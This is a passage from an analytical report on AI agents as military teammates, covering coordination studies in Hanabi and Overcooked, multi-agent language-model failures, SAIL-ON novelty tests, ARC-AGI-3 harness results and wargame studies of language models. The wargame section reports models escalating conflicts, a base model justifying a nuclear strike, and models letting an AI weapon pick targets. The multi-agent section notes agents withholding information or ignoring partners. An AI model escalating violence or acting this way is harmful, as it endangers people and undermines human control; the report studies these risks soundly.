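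Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, makes an agent practise with a copy of itself that has its labels shuffled. In the lever game, the nine equal levers swap places at random for each partner. A habit such as "always take the third from the left" then stops working, and only the 0.9 lever remains reliable. Self-play maximizes *J(π₁, π₂)*, the expected reward when one partner follows policy *π₁* and the other *π₂*. Other-Play instead maximizes the average of

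*J(π₁, φ(π₂))*

over every relabelling *φ* that leaves the game itself unchanged. This is domain randomization applied to a partner's habits instead of to the weather or the aircraft, and engineers likewise have to tell the algorithm which things are interchangeable.

### Hanabi between programs

In the card game Hanabi, players try to stack cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings, called conventions. Hu and colleagues trained agents by self-play, and one of them used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

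Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. For Other-Play, they shuffled the cards' colours. In two of the methods, the agents also had to predict which of their own cards they could play or discard.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
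| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with a familiar partner are almost identical, so a developer couldn't tell from them alone which agents could work with a stranger. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it ties an agent's moves to facts about the cards. Other-Play also left some private habits in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours can't remove a habit that is the same for every colour. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows mathematically that Other-Play can also fail when several different strategies score equally well under it, unless the agents share a rule for breaking ties.

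Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind, so that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17 points, and that the best hand-written agent had averaged 15 with people. Other-Play was therefore a big improvement on self-play, but not clearly better than hand-written rules.

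### Equal scores and unequal trust

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, compared the two kinds of partner directly in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021). Each of 29 adults played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written agent that uses common human conventions. The order varied, and players didn't know which partner was which. They rated the partnership after every game and compared the two partners at the end.

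Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709), though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. The players expressed a much clearer preference. In the final comparison, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better Hanabi player. They were split on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some players found the learned agent little effort because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

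After single games, players rated teamwork with SmartBot higher, but their trust in the two agents differed significantly only when they compared them directly. Much of the dislike of the other agent came from the 19 players who considered themselves experienced. The ten novices rated the two agents about the same. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article about the study says that all 29 players clearly preferred SmartBot, which is a stronger claim than the paper's averages support.

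The similar scores matter for a combat team because they rule out the simplest explanation for people's dislike of the learned agent, that it lost them points. Three players reached 24 points in a game with it and still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot. The scores also show no measurable benefit from training an agent specifically to work with strangers.

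The preferences matter because a crew can ignore an agent it dislikes or switch it off, while players in the experiment had to keep playing with theirs. Suppose an operator makes the right decision 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time when following an agent's advice. If she ignores the advice in half of all cases, chosen at random, the gain shrinks from ten percentage points to five. Siu gives the example of a missile-defence assistant, whose users would be experts with 25 years on ships, the kind of people most likely to reject it. But people don't always prefer the partner they perform better with. The player who scored 70 points with one partner and 35 with the other preferred the partner with the lower score.

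In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best-rated partners. At its simplest level, this method teaches an agent to act on what the game reveals rather than on habits formed with a partner. The 2021 study had left open whether learned partners could be more popular than hand-written ones, and these results show that they can.

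Players gave SmartBot and the Other-Play agent similar teamwork ratings this time. The 2025 paper describes this as agreeing with earlier work, although the 2021 players clearly preferred SmartBot. The mix of players may explain the change, since most of the 2021 players considered themselves experts and most of the later ones came from a general pool of research volunteers.

Scores were again only weakly related to preferences, even though players earned a dollar for each point they averaged. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.20, so score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obvious blunders seem to have mattered more. Players could press a button when a move looked questionable, and of the presses that came after an agent played a card, 43% were for plays that the agent had enough information to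 know would fail. To make such ratings easier to compare between studies, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed standard questionnaires using data from 409 people, 94 of whom had played Hanabi with human, rule-based and learned partners.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so some of their trouble comes from missing information. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the video game Overcooked, both players see everything. They play cooks who put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it for 20 points.

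Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five small kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this network as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents by self-play and others in a population that practised together. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two, where the network imitated people poorly. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

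The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably made the agents look better than they were. The agent trained with the human model could both lead and follow.

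Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation but thought it unlikely: practising with a clumsy imitation of a person might help simply by exposing an agent to more situations, whether or not the imitation resembles anybody. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that seeing too few situations in training accounts for much of the difficulty separately trained agents have in working together.

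A guessing game separates the two explanations. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. They don't need a convention, because whichever button Alice presses, the bulb's number being odd or even tells Bob the animal. But agents trained by self-play failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

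In Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that began each practice game from a position taken from games between different agents. The second group still practised only with themselves, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with other agents.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, stranger | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, stranger |
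|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting positions more than doubled the scores with strangers in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. But 60% of the original gap between partners and strangers remains in Coordination Ring, so Gessler and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their method nearly closes the gap in every kitchen. The starting positions also came from games among the same ten agents that later played together, which makes the test easier than playing with a real stranger.

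Human partners are even less familiar to an agent than other agents are. The table shows almost no gap in Cramped Room, but when people playing there with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' study left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. An agent that copes with every other agent in a laboratory may still fail with a soldier who puts equipment in an unusual place.

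Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game in which varied positions are not enough. Cooks can see only part of the kitchen, recipes change, and one cook may have to work out what the other knows from the other's actions. In some kitchens, no fixed policy can succeed with strangers, because the partners have to agree on a method during the game. Other-Play helped, but every method they tested did poorly in many of these kitchens, especially where partners had to adapt to each other.

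### Teams of language models

Several agents built on language models can split a job between them, for example by having one write a plan and another check it. These teams also often fail, even though the agents share a language and can tell each other what they are doing.

The best-known collection of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts studied five multi-agent systems on 150 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types, which fall into three groups: poor team design, misalignment between agents, and failure to check the work or stop at the right time. Clearer roles and better organisation did not remove the failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later collection of more than 1,600 runs from seven systems. A language model helped label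 runs on this scale, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), so some labels may be wrong.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates for these types of failure. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, but the largest part of that, 13.2%, is agents acting against their own stated reasoning, which an agent can do without a partner. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9% and withholding information for 0.8%. Repeating a finished step is more common than either, at 15.7%. Another taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often similar exchanges end in a correct one.

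Some failures do come from the teamwork. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system called AgentVerse, which first asks a language model to recruit a set number of team members and list them in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on a set of maths problems and 53% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In these cases the team never produced an answer, whereas an agent working alone wouldn't have needed to recruit anyone. The researchers picked this case because its results were unusually bad, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors.

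Agents can also talk each other out of a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimated the probability of an event. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates and dropped a correct minority view. In another, they worked in sequence, and the later agents made a confident estimate from weak evidence because none of them had checked the evidence. A targeting staff could make the same mistake if one agent's guess about a vehicle reached the commander as an established fact.

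Whether another agent helps depends partly on how a team combines its work. If five agents in a chain each do their part correctly 95% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, the chain succeeds 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A single agent that gets the whole job right 80% of the time would be better. If three such agents each do the whole job and vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time, provided that their mistakes are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes this kind of redundancy. But three copies of one model may well make the same mistake, which voting can't correct. Discussing the answer before voting can also lead agents to share a mistake.

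The review reports that teams continue to underperform single agents. These figures from failed runs can't show whether that is true, or how often, without results from a single agent given the same model, tasks and computing time. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models alone would not remove every type of failure. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a military would need to repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

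### What the repairs require

Training with varied partners helps most when unfamiliar partners lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that deliberately used different conventions, then tested it and three other agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only that agent beat people's average score with an expert human partner, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

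Partners can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a varied pool of partners, all trying to score as many points as possible. When a human wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures. To prepare an agent to work with troops, engineers would have to simulate soldiers who are tired or cautious, or who have orders the agent doesn't know about. Allied forces and drone makers could supply their own agents as practice partners, perhaps as sealed programs that hide the code. Practice would still expose how those agents behave, which their owners may want to keep secret.

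**Modelling the partner** requires recordings of its behaviour. Sixteen games per kitchen were enough to help in Overcooked, but a combat team has far more tasks, and troops may act differently under fire than in recorded exercises. Allies would also have to share data on how their forces fight, which states are often reluctant to do. Drones are easier to model in one respect, since a maker can supply a copy of the actual policy instead of an imitation, although that copy goes out of date with the next software update.

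**Explicit communication** is the most direct fix when the problem is an arbitrary choice. In the lever game, both players would earn the full point if one could send a single message naming a lever. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), arrows on the screen show a human where the agent will probably go next. Ross Allen, one of the Lincoln Laboratory researchers, hypothesized that people would trust an agent more if it could explain a strange move afterwards.

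Troops may not have time to read such messages in a fight. Allies need compatible radios and an agreed meaning for each message, and makers of different drones must all follow the same standard exactly. An enemy can also jam the link, but most research on teams of aircraft assumes that messages arrive. Partners therefore need a default for when they lose contact, such as returning to an agreed point, which would serve the same purpose as the 0.9 lever.

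Other-Play could help drones find such a default without exchanging messages. Hu and colleagues had in mind a similar case, where cars from different firms meet in traffic. But every maker would have to use the method, treat the same things as interchangeable and break ties in the same way. If one maker used ordinary self-play, its drones might never choose the default the others had learned. If the makers can talk beforehand, writing the default into a standard is simpler.

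**Joint practice** lets partners learn each other's habits before a mistake does serious harm. In the 2021 Hanabi study, players scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first, whichever agent they had started with. Siu and colleagues also note that human players normally agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, which the experiment didn't allow. If engineers freeze an agent's policy, only the troops can adapt, but an update that changes the agent's habits can undo some of the benefit of their practice.

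Allied forces would have to train with the version of the agent that will fight beside them. Drones from different makers need tests in every combination, because two agents that each work well with a third may not work well with each other. Ten types of drone make 45 pairs to test, and an update to one type means repeating nine of the tests.

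## Learning by trial and error when the rules change

Troops can practise with a new drone before a battle, but an agent that meets an unknown weapon must respond on the spot. If engineers have frozen its policy, it keeps acting as it did before, like the firefighting coordinator that used tactics from an easy scenario in a hard one. If it can still learn, it has to try something else, and each mistake has consequences.

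### What a trial costs

Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results to learn about them, and exploitation means using the action that looks best so far. Suppose an enemy's new missile makes an agent's usual tactic unreliable, and exactly one of five untried tactics works against it. An agent that tries them in random order is equally likely to try 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 wrong ones first. These failures do almost no harm in a simulator. In combat, if each failure loses an aircraft, the agent will lose two on average and has a one-in-five chance of losing four.

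Whether exploring is worth the lost aircraft depends on how many missions remain. Suppose the usual tactic now loses an aircraft on 30% of missions, each wrong tactic always loses one, and the right tactic never does. Over five missions, an agent that sticks to the usual tactic loses 1.5 aircraft on average, while one that explores loses two. Over ten missions, the first loses three on average and the second still loses two. Their losses are equal at about seven missions, but a commander seldom knows whether the enemy will use the same missile that long.

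This example also assumes that one trial shows whether a tactic works. In a real fight, a good tactic can lose and a bad one can win. Suppose the right tactic wins 70% of fights and each of the other four wins 30%. If the agent picks one at random and wins, the probability that it has found the right one is:

*(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37*

The agent is still more likely to have picked a wrong tactic. Five wins in a row would raise the probability that its tactic is right to about 95%, but even the right tactic wins five in a row only 17% of the time. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning with far more than five possible actions, which helps explain why it needs so many attempts.

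### Changing the rules without warning

DARPA funded a research programme on this problem, SAIL-ON, from 2019 to 2023. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) said that AI systems adapted poorly to an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the Pentagon hoped to use the research in machines ranging from disaster-relief robots to self-driving military vehicles.

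*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which ten teams built agents and six other teams designed the tests. The builders weren't allowed to know what would change. In earlier research the same people had often done both jobs, so the changes weren't truly unexpected. The secrecy made the tests more realistic but made the results harder for outside reviewers to check.

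The tests used image recognition, a separate military simulation and games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. Holder and colleagues illustrate the eight types of change with chess. An opponent might use a new opening, the rooks and bishops might swap places, captured pieces might return after a delay, or a player might have to capture one piece of each type to win.

In each trial, an agent played a series of games under the normal rules until the evaluators changed something without announcing it. The change stayed in place for the remaining games. The agent had to report that something had changed and recover its performance. An agent with no special ability to adapt also played, for comparison.

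A detection counted as correct only if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before, so even rare false alarms add up. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game would spoil about 40% of its trials if the change came after 50 games. For correct detections, the evaluators also counted how many games passed before the alarm.

They scored recovery in two ways:

*reaction = agent's performance after the change / ordinary agent's performance before it*

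*advantage = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + ordinary agent's performance after)*

If the ordinary agent won 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the adaptive agent won 45% after it, the reaction score would be 0.75 and the advantage 0.6. An advantage above 0.5 means the adaptive agent coped better.

The evaluators also calculated the advantage separately for the first and last tenth of the games after the change, because a slow learner can finish with a good score. To account for learning speed, *NovPhy* (2023), a test based on physics games, measures the area under an agent's success curve. Suppose two agents fail every task at first and then succeed 80% of the time, but one improves after 10 of 100 tasks and the other after 80. They finish with the same success rate, but their areas are 0.72 and 0.16. In war, the slower agent could run out of aircraft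 before it recovers.

### Results from Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results from an independent evaluator's tests of one SAIL-ON agent. Each trial had 100 games of Monopoly against three scripted opponents, so a player no better than the others would win about 25% of them.

The labels for the changes probably refer to new classes of things, new attributes (such as a different price) and new representations (familiar information in a different form). The evaluators graded each change as easy, medium or hard. The last two columns show the best result by any competing team.

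| Change | Detected | Games won | Detected, best competitor | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | – | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 20% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 20% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 80% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 20% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 3% | 58% |
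| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 13% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 20% | 68% |

Averaged over the nine kinds of change, the agent won 70% of its games, only seven percentage points less than when nothing changed. But the hard class change cut its wins to 29%, hardly better than an average player and well below its best competitor. A commander who saw only the average would not know that one kind of change had removed almost all of the agent's advantage.

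Noticing a change did not reliably help the agent cope with it. It detected the hard class change slightly more often than the easier ones but still lost most of its games. When the hard change was to representation, it missed two thirds of the changes but won 82% of its games. Across the whole programme, Holder and colleagues likewise found that some agents kept performing well without adapting, because their methods didn't depend on what had changed. Describing the change correctly didn't help agents adapt much either.

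The difficulty grades were also a poor guide to how well the agent would play. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) defines them by how hard a change is to detect and adapt to, yet this agent won more games after the hard representation change than after the easy one. Holder and colleagues conclude that nobody has a clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends on the agent. A military therefore can't test an agent on a few "hard" changes and assume it will handle the easier ones.

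These results date from early in the programme. Holder and colleagues report that in later tests with physics games, agents had become better at detecting and adapting to changes but still did worse than people.

### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a similar ability in newer systems. The agent receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when the test came out in March 2026, each of the 135 games was solved by at least one person without instructions.

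The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each completed level it is:

*(human actions / agent's actions)²*

with a maximum of 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human standard therefore gets 25%. A score of 60% doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every frontier model tested scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 62.7% by September. The same model scored 99.9% when it ran in different software.

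This software, called a harness, shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that earlier work remains available.

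The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", and 34 points lower with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Access to its earlier work apparently mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

An earlier comparison exaggerates this effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares a score of 7.8% for an older OpenAI model on the official harness with 38.3% on OpenAI's own. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two scores probably come from different games. The model scored 7.8% on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished and 13.33% on the public ones, and 38.3% is about three times the public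 score.

Newer models have done better still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article in a small technology outlet, gives the latest Standard scores. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the higher scores. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably also come from an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
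| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Some smaller models remain far behind. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%. This matters because an aircraft whose link to a data centre is jammed would have to rely on a model small enough to run on board. But a small model can do much better with suitable tools. ARC Prize (2026) gave an early prize to the company Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that writes and runs code between moves. Tufa Labs later won the main ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and all the winning programs can run offline.

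### How much the puzzles show about combat

These scores are strong evidence that current language models can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. The argument that a learned agent needs thousands of attempts at every new task no longer holds for such puzzles.

It is less certain how unfamiliar the puzzles are, because developers have known their format since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of similar games. In one with common mechanics, Anthropic's model Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Training on similar puzzles could explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic trained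 the model that way.

Exploration is also much easier and less risky in the puzzles than in combat. The same action in the same position always has the same result, so one trial can establish what an action does. In the example of the five tactics, even after a win, the agent had the wrong tactic more often than not. A wasted action in a puzzle lowers the score a little, but it doesn't destroy an aircraft or kill anyone.

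The games also put no time pressure on the agent. Only actions count towards the score, so an agent can think for as long as its developers will pay for, whereas the dogfighting agent Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second. The games also have no enemy trying to mislead the agent, while an opponent in war can let a bad tactic succeed twice so that the agent relies on it the third time. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

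### Learning with fewer real losses

Astra learned the games in context, using what it had observed and written down without changing the numbers in its network. It kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code of its own. Learning this way is fast and can't erase older skills, but the agent loses what it has learned if its notes are incomplete or disappear. The difference between the harnesses shows how much this can matter. Large language models are also too slow to fly a dogfight move by move, so they would more plausibly revise a plan between fights and leave the flying to a faster policy.

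In **planning with a learned model**, the agent builds a model of how its surroundings work and tests actions in it before trying them for real. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program. The agent checked the program against everything it had seen so far, corrected it and then used it to plan. Several SAIL-ON agents similarly treated a failed prediction as a sign that their model needed repair.

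The researchers measured the 99% themselves on public games, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with another model or setting and kept the better result. This is a reasonable way to find out what a method can do, but an air force can't refight a battle it has lost.

In a deterministic game, a single wrong prediction proves that the agent's model of the rules is wrong. In combat, a wrong prediction might be due to a gust of wind or a faulty sensor. An agent that corrects its model after every surprise will learn from noise, but one that waits for more evidence will repeat any real mistake while it waits.

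**Rehearsal in simulation** makes it possible to find the right one of the five tactics without losing any aircraft, and to try each tactic thousands of times to rule out luck. Holder and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of iterations, which makes it impractical where no large-scale simulation exists. The simulator must also include the new missile, so somebody has to observe it first, probably when it shoots something down, and model it well enough that the tactic that wins in simulation also wins in the air. Rehearsal can therefore reduce losses only after the first few encounters.

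### Falling back to a safe behaviour

An agent that can't cope with a new situation may still be able to abort its mission. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military scenario in which SAIL-ON gave partial credit for this. An agent got 1 point for recognising the change and destroying its target, 0.5 for recognising the change and aborting, and 0 for failing, which included losing friendly forces or running out of time.

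If *p* is the probability of success, continuing is worth *p* points on average, so the agent should abort when *p* is below one half. This assumes that failure is as much worse than aborting as success is better. If failure is three times as bad, for example because it destroys an expensive aircraft, the agent should abort unless *p* is above 75%. The score also doesn't distinguish between losing one aircraft and losing ten.

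The rule works only if the agent estimates *p* well. An agent as overconfident as the Air Force's missile recogniser, which estimated its own accuracy at 90%, would continue under either threshold. A separate check for unfamiliar situations can help, but every false alarm ends a mission that might have succeeded.

The fallback also has to be safe in the new situation. An agent can't fly home by satellite navigation if jamming blocks the signal. Circling until a person takes over may be safe over friendly territory, but an aircraft that does so within range of enemy missiles could be shot down. If an agent defending a ship aborts, it could let an incoming missile through.

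If strange manoeuvres trigger the fallback and make an agent go home, an enemy who learns this can protect a target by flying strangely. Engineers could make the agent less likely to abort, but it would then continue more often in situations it can't handle.

### Letting fielded weapons keep learning

Little is publicly known about how weapons perform if they keep learning in service. The SAIL-ON agents adapted by themselves, but in games and simulations. Project Maven's recognisers in Ukraine changed because suppliers retrained them. Holder and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which developers collect data from many vehicles, retrain the software and send out a new version. This is slower than learning on the spot, but the developers can test the new version before anyone depends on it.

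A weapon that changes its own policy soon differs from the version that its developers tested. One aircraft might learn to turn left to avoid a missile while another learns to turn right, and the team could then lose the coordination it had practised. An enemy could also behave in ways that influence what the aircraft learn, which would be a battlefield form of the data poisoning that Horowitz and colleagues warn about.

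Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, a sudden loss of earlier abilities when they learn something new. The firefighting coordinator that trained on one scenario after the other probably had a mild form of this problem. An aircraft that adapts to a week of heavy jamming could become worse at fighting without jamming, and nobody would notice until the jamming stopped.

Holder and colleagues mention two partial remedies. One limits changes to the parts of a network that store earlier knowledge, and the other mixes old examples into the new training. Both were designed mainly for learning over a long period, and Holder and colleagues consider more robust methods essential for sudden changes that demand a quick response. An air force could instead let aircraft record their experience without learning from it in flight, retrain one shared policy on the ground and repeat the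 old tests before installing it. The aircraft would keep making the same mistake until the update arrived, which might take one night or several weeks.

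## Language models as planners and commanders in wargames

Large language models are too slow to control an aircraft in a dogfight, but a staff planning air strikes has minutes to decide, and a government in a crisis may have days. Researchers have therefore tested these models as planners, advisers and stand-ins for national leaders, mostly in wargames, where players make decisions in a simulated conflict and a referee or a set of rules determines the consequences.

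### How a language model becomes a commander

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries without further training. Each model received a prompt with instructions to make military and foreign-policy decisions for its country, a description of the countries' goals, and a list of 27 possible actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. On each of 14 simulated days, the model wrote down its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions, plus any messages to other countries. Another language model summarised the consequences, and the summary was added to the next day's prompt. An assistant for a real military staff could work in much the same way, with a briefing on real forces as the prompt and an officer reading the answer.

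A language model, unlike the dogfighting agent Falco, is trained on histories and works on strategy, so it can produce a plausible plan for almost any crisis. But the plan may change if someone rewords the briefing or asks again. It may also rest on a false statement or an unchecked guess about the enemy.

Asking again can change the answer because models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. If a word *w* has probability *p(w)* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is:

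*p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)*

where the sum is over all possible next words *v*. Suppose the next word in a recommendation is "withdraw" with probability 60% and "advance" with probability 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, "withdraw" rises to 88%, and at 0 the model always picks it. Every word affects the ones that follow, so one different word early on can lead to a different plan.

### Countries run by models

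Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations with each of five models in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight countries. Each action counted toward an escalation score: −2 for a conciliatory action, 0 for a neutral one, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario.

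| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

The paper's claim that all five models escalated depends partly on this scoring. One act of non-violent escalation outweighs five conciliatory acts, so a positive score is easy to reach. GPT-4 also scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat without any violence, partly because it took roughly three times as many actions. Most of the score increases over the simulations were not statistically significant.

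The evidence against GPT-3.5 is stronger. In the neutral scenario, its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%. Rivera and colleagues report the increase as 256%, but that figure is the final score as a percentage of the first. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score also jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

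GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that uses people's ratings to make a model safer and better at following instructions. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack in the neutral scenario, so the later training probably made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because the base model received a shorter history of past events.

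### Models compared with experts

Rivera and colleagues' game had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in one wargame. The players advised the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. On the first move, they decided when American ships could fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and on the second move the players planned a response to China's reaction.

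The game had 21 possible actions. The difference between how often the model and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, ten with GPT-4 and nine with GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically.

The models' choices changed with their instructions, but not always in a sensible direction. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they less often chose some of the orders to hold fire. Being readier to fire doesn't clearly violate the priorities, since protecting American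 lives came first. But a staff that added them to restrain a model could make it readier to fire instead.

The seemingly harmless step of having the models write out a team discussion before deciding had a similar effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been less aggressive than the experts, became more aggressive and came closer to them, while GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss their options.

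Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference. This is a serious problem for using these models to predict how a particular leader would act. However, the three models are old, and newer ones may play roles better.

### Different answers to the same crisis

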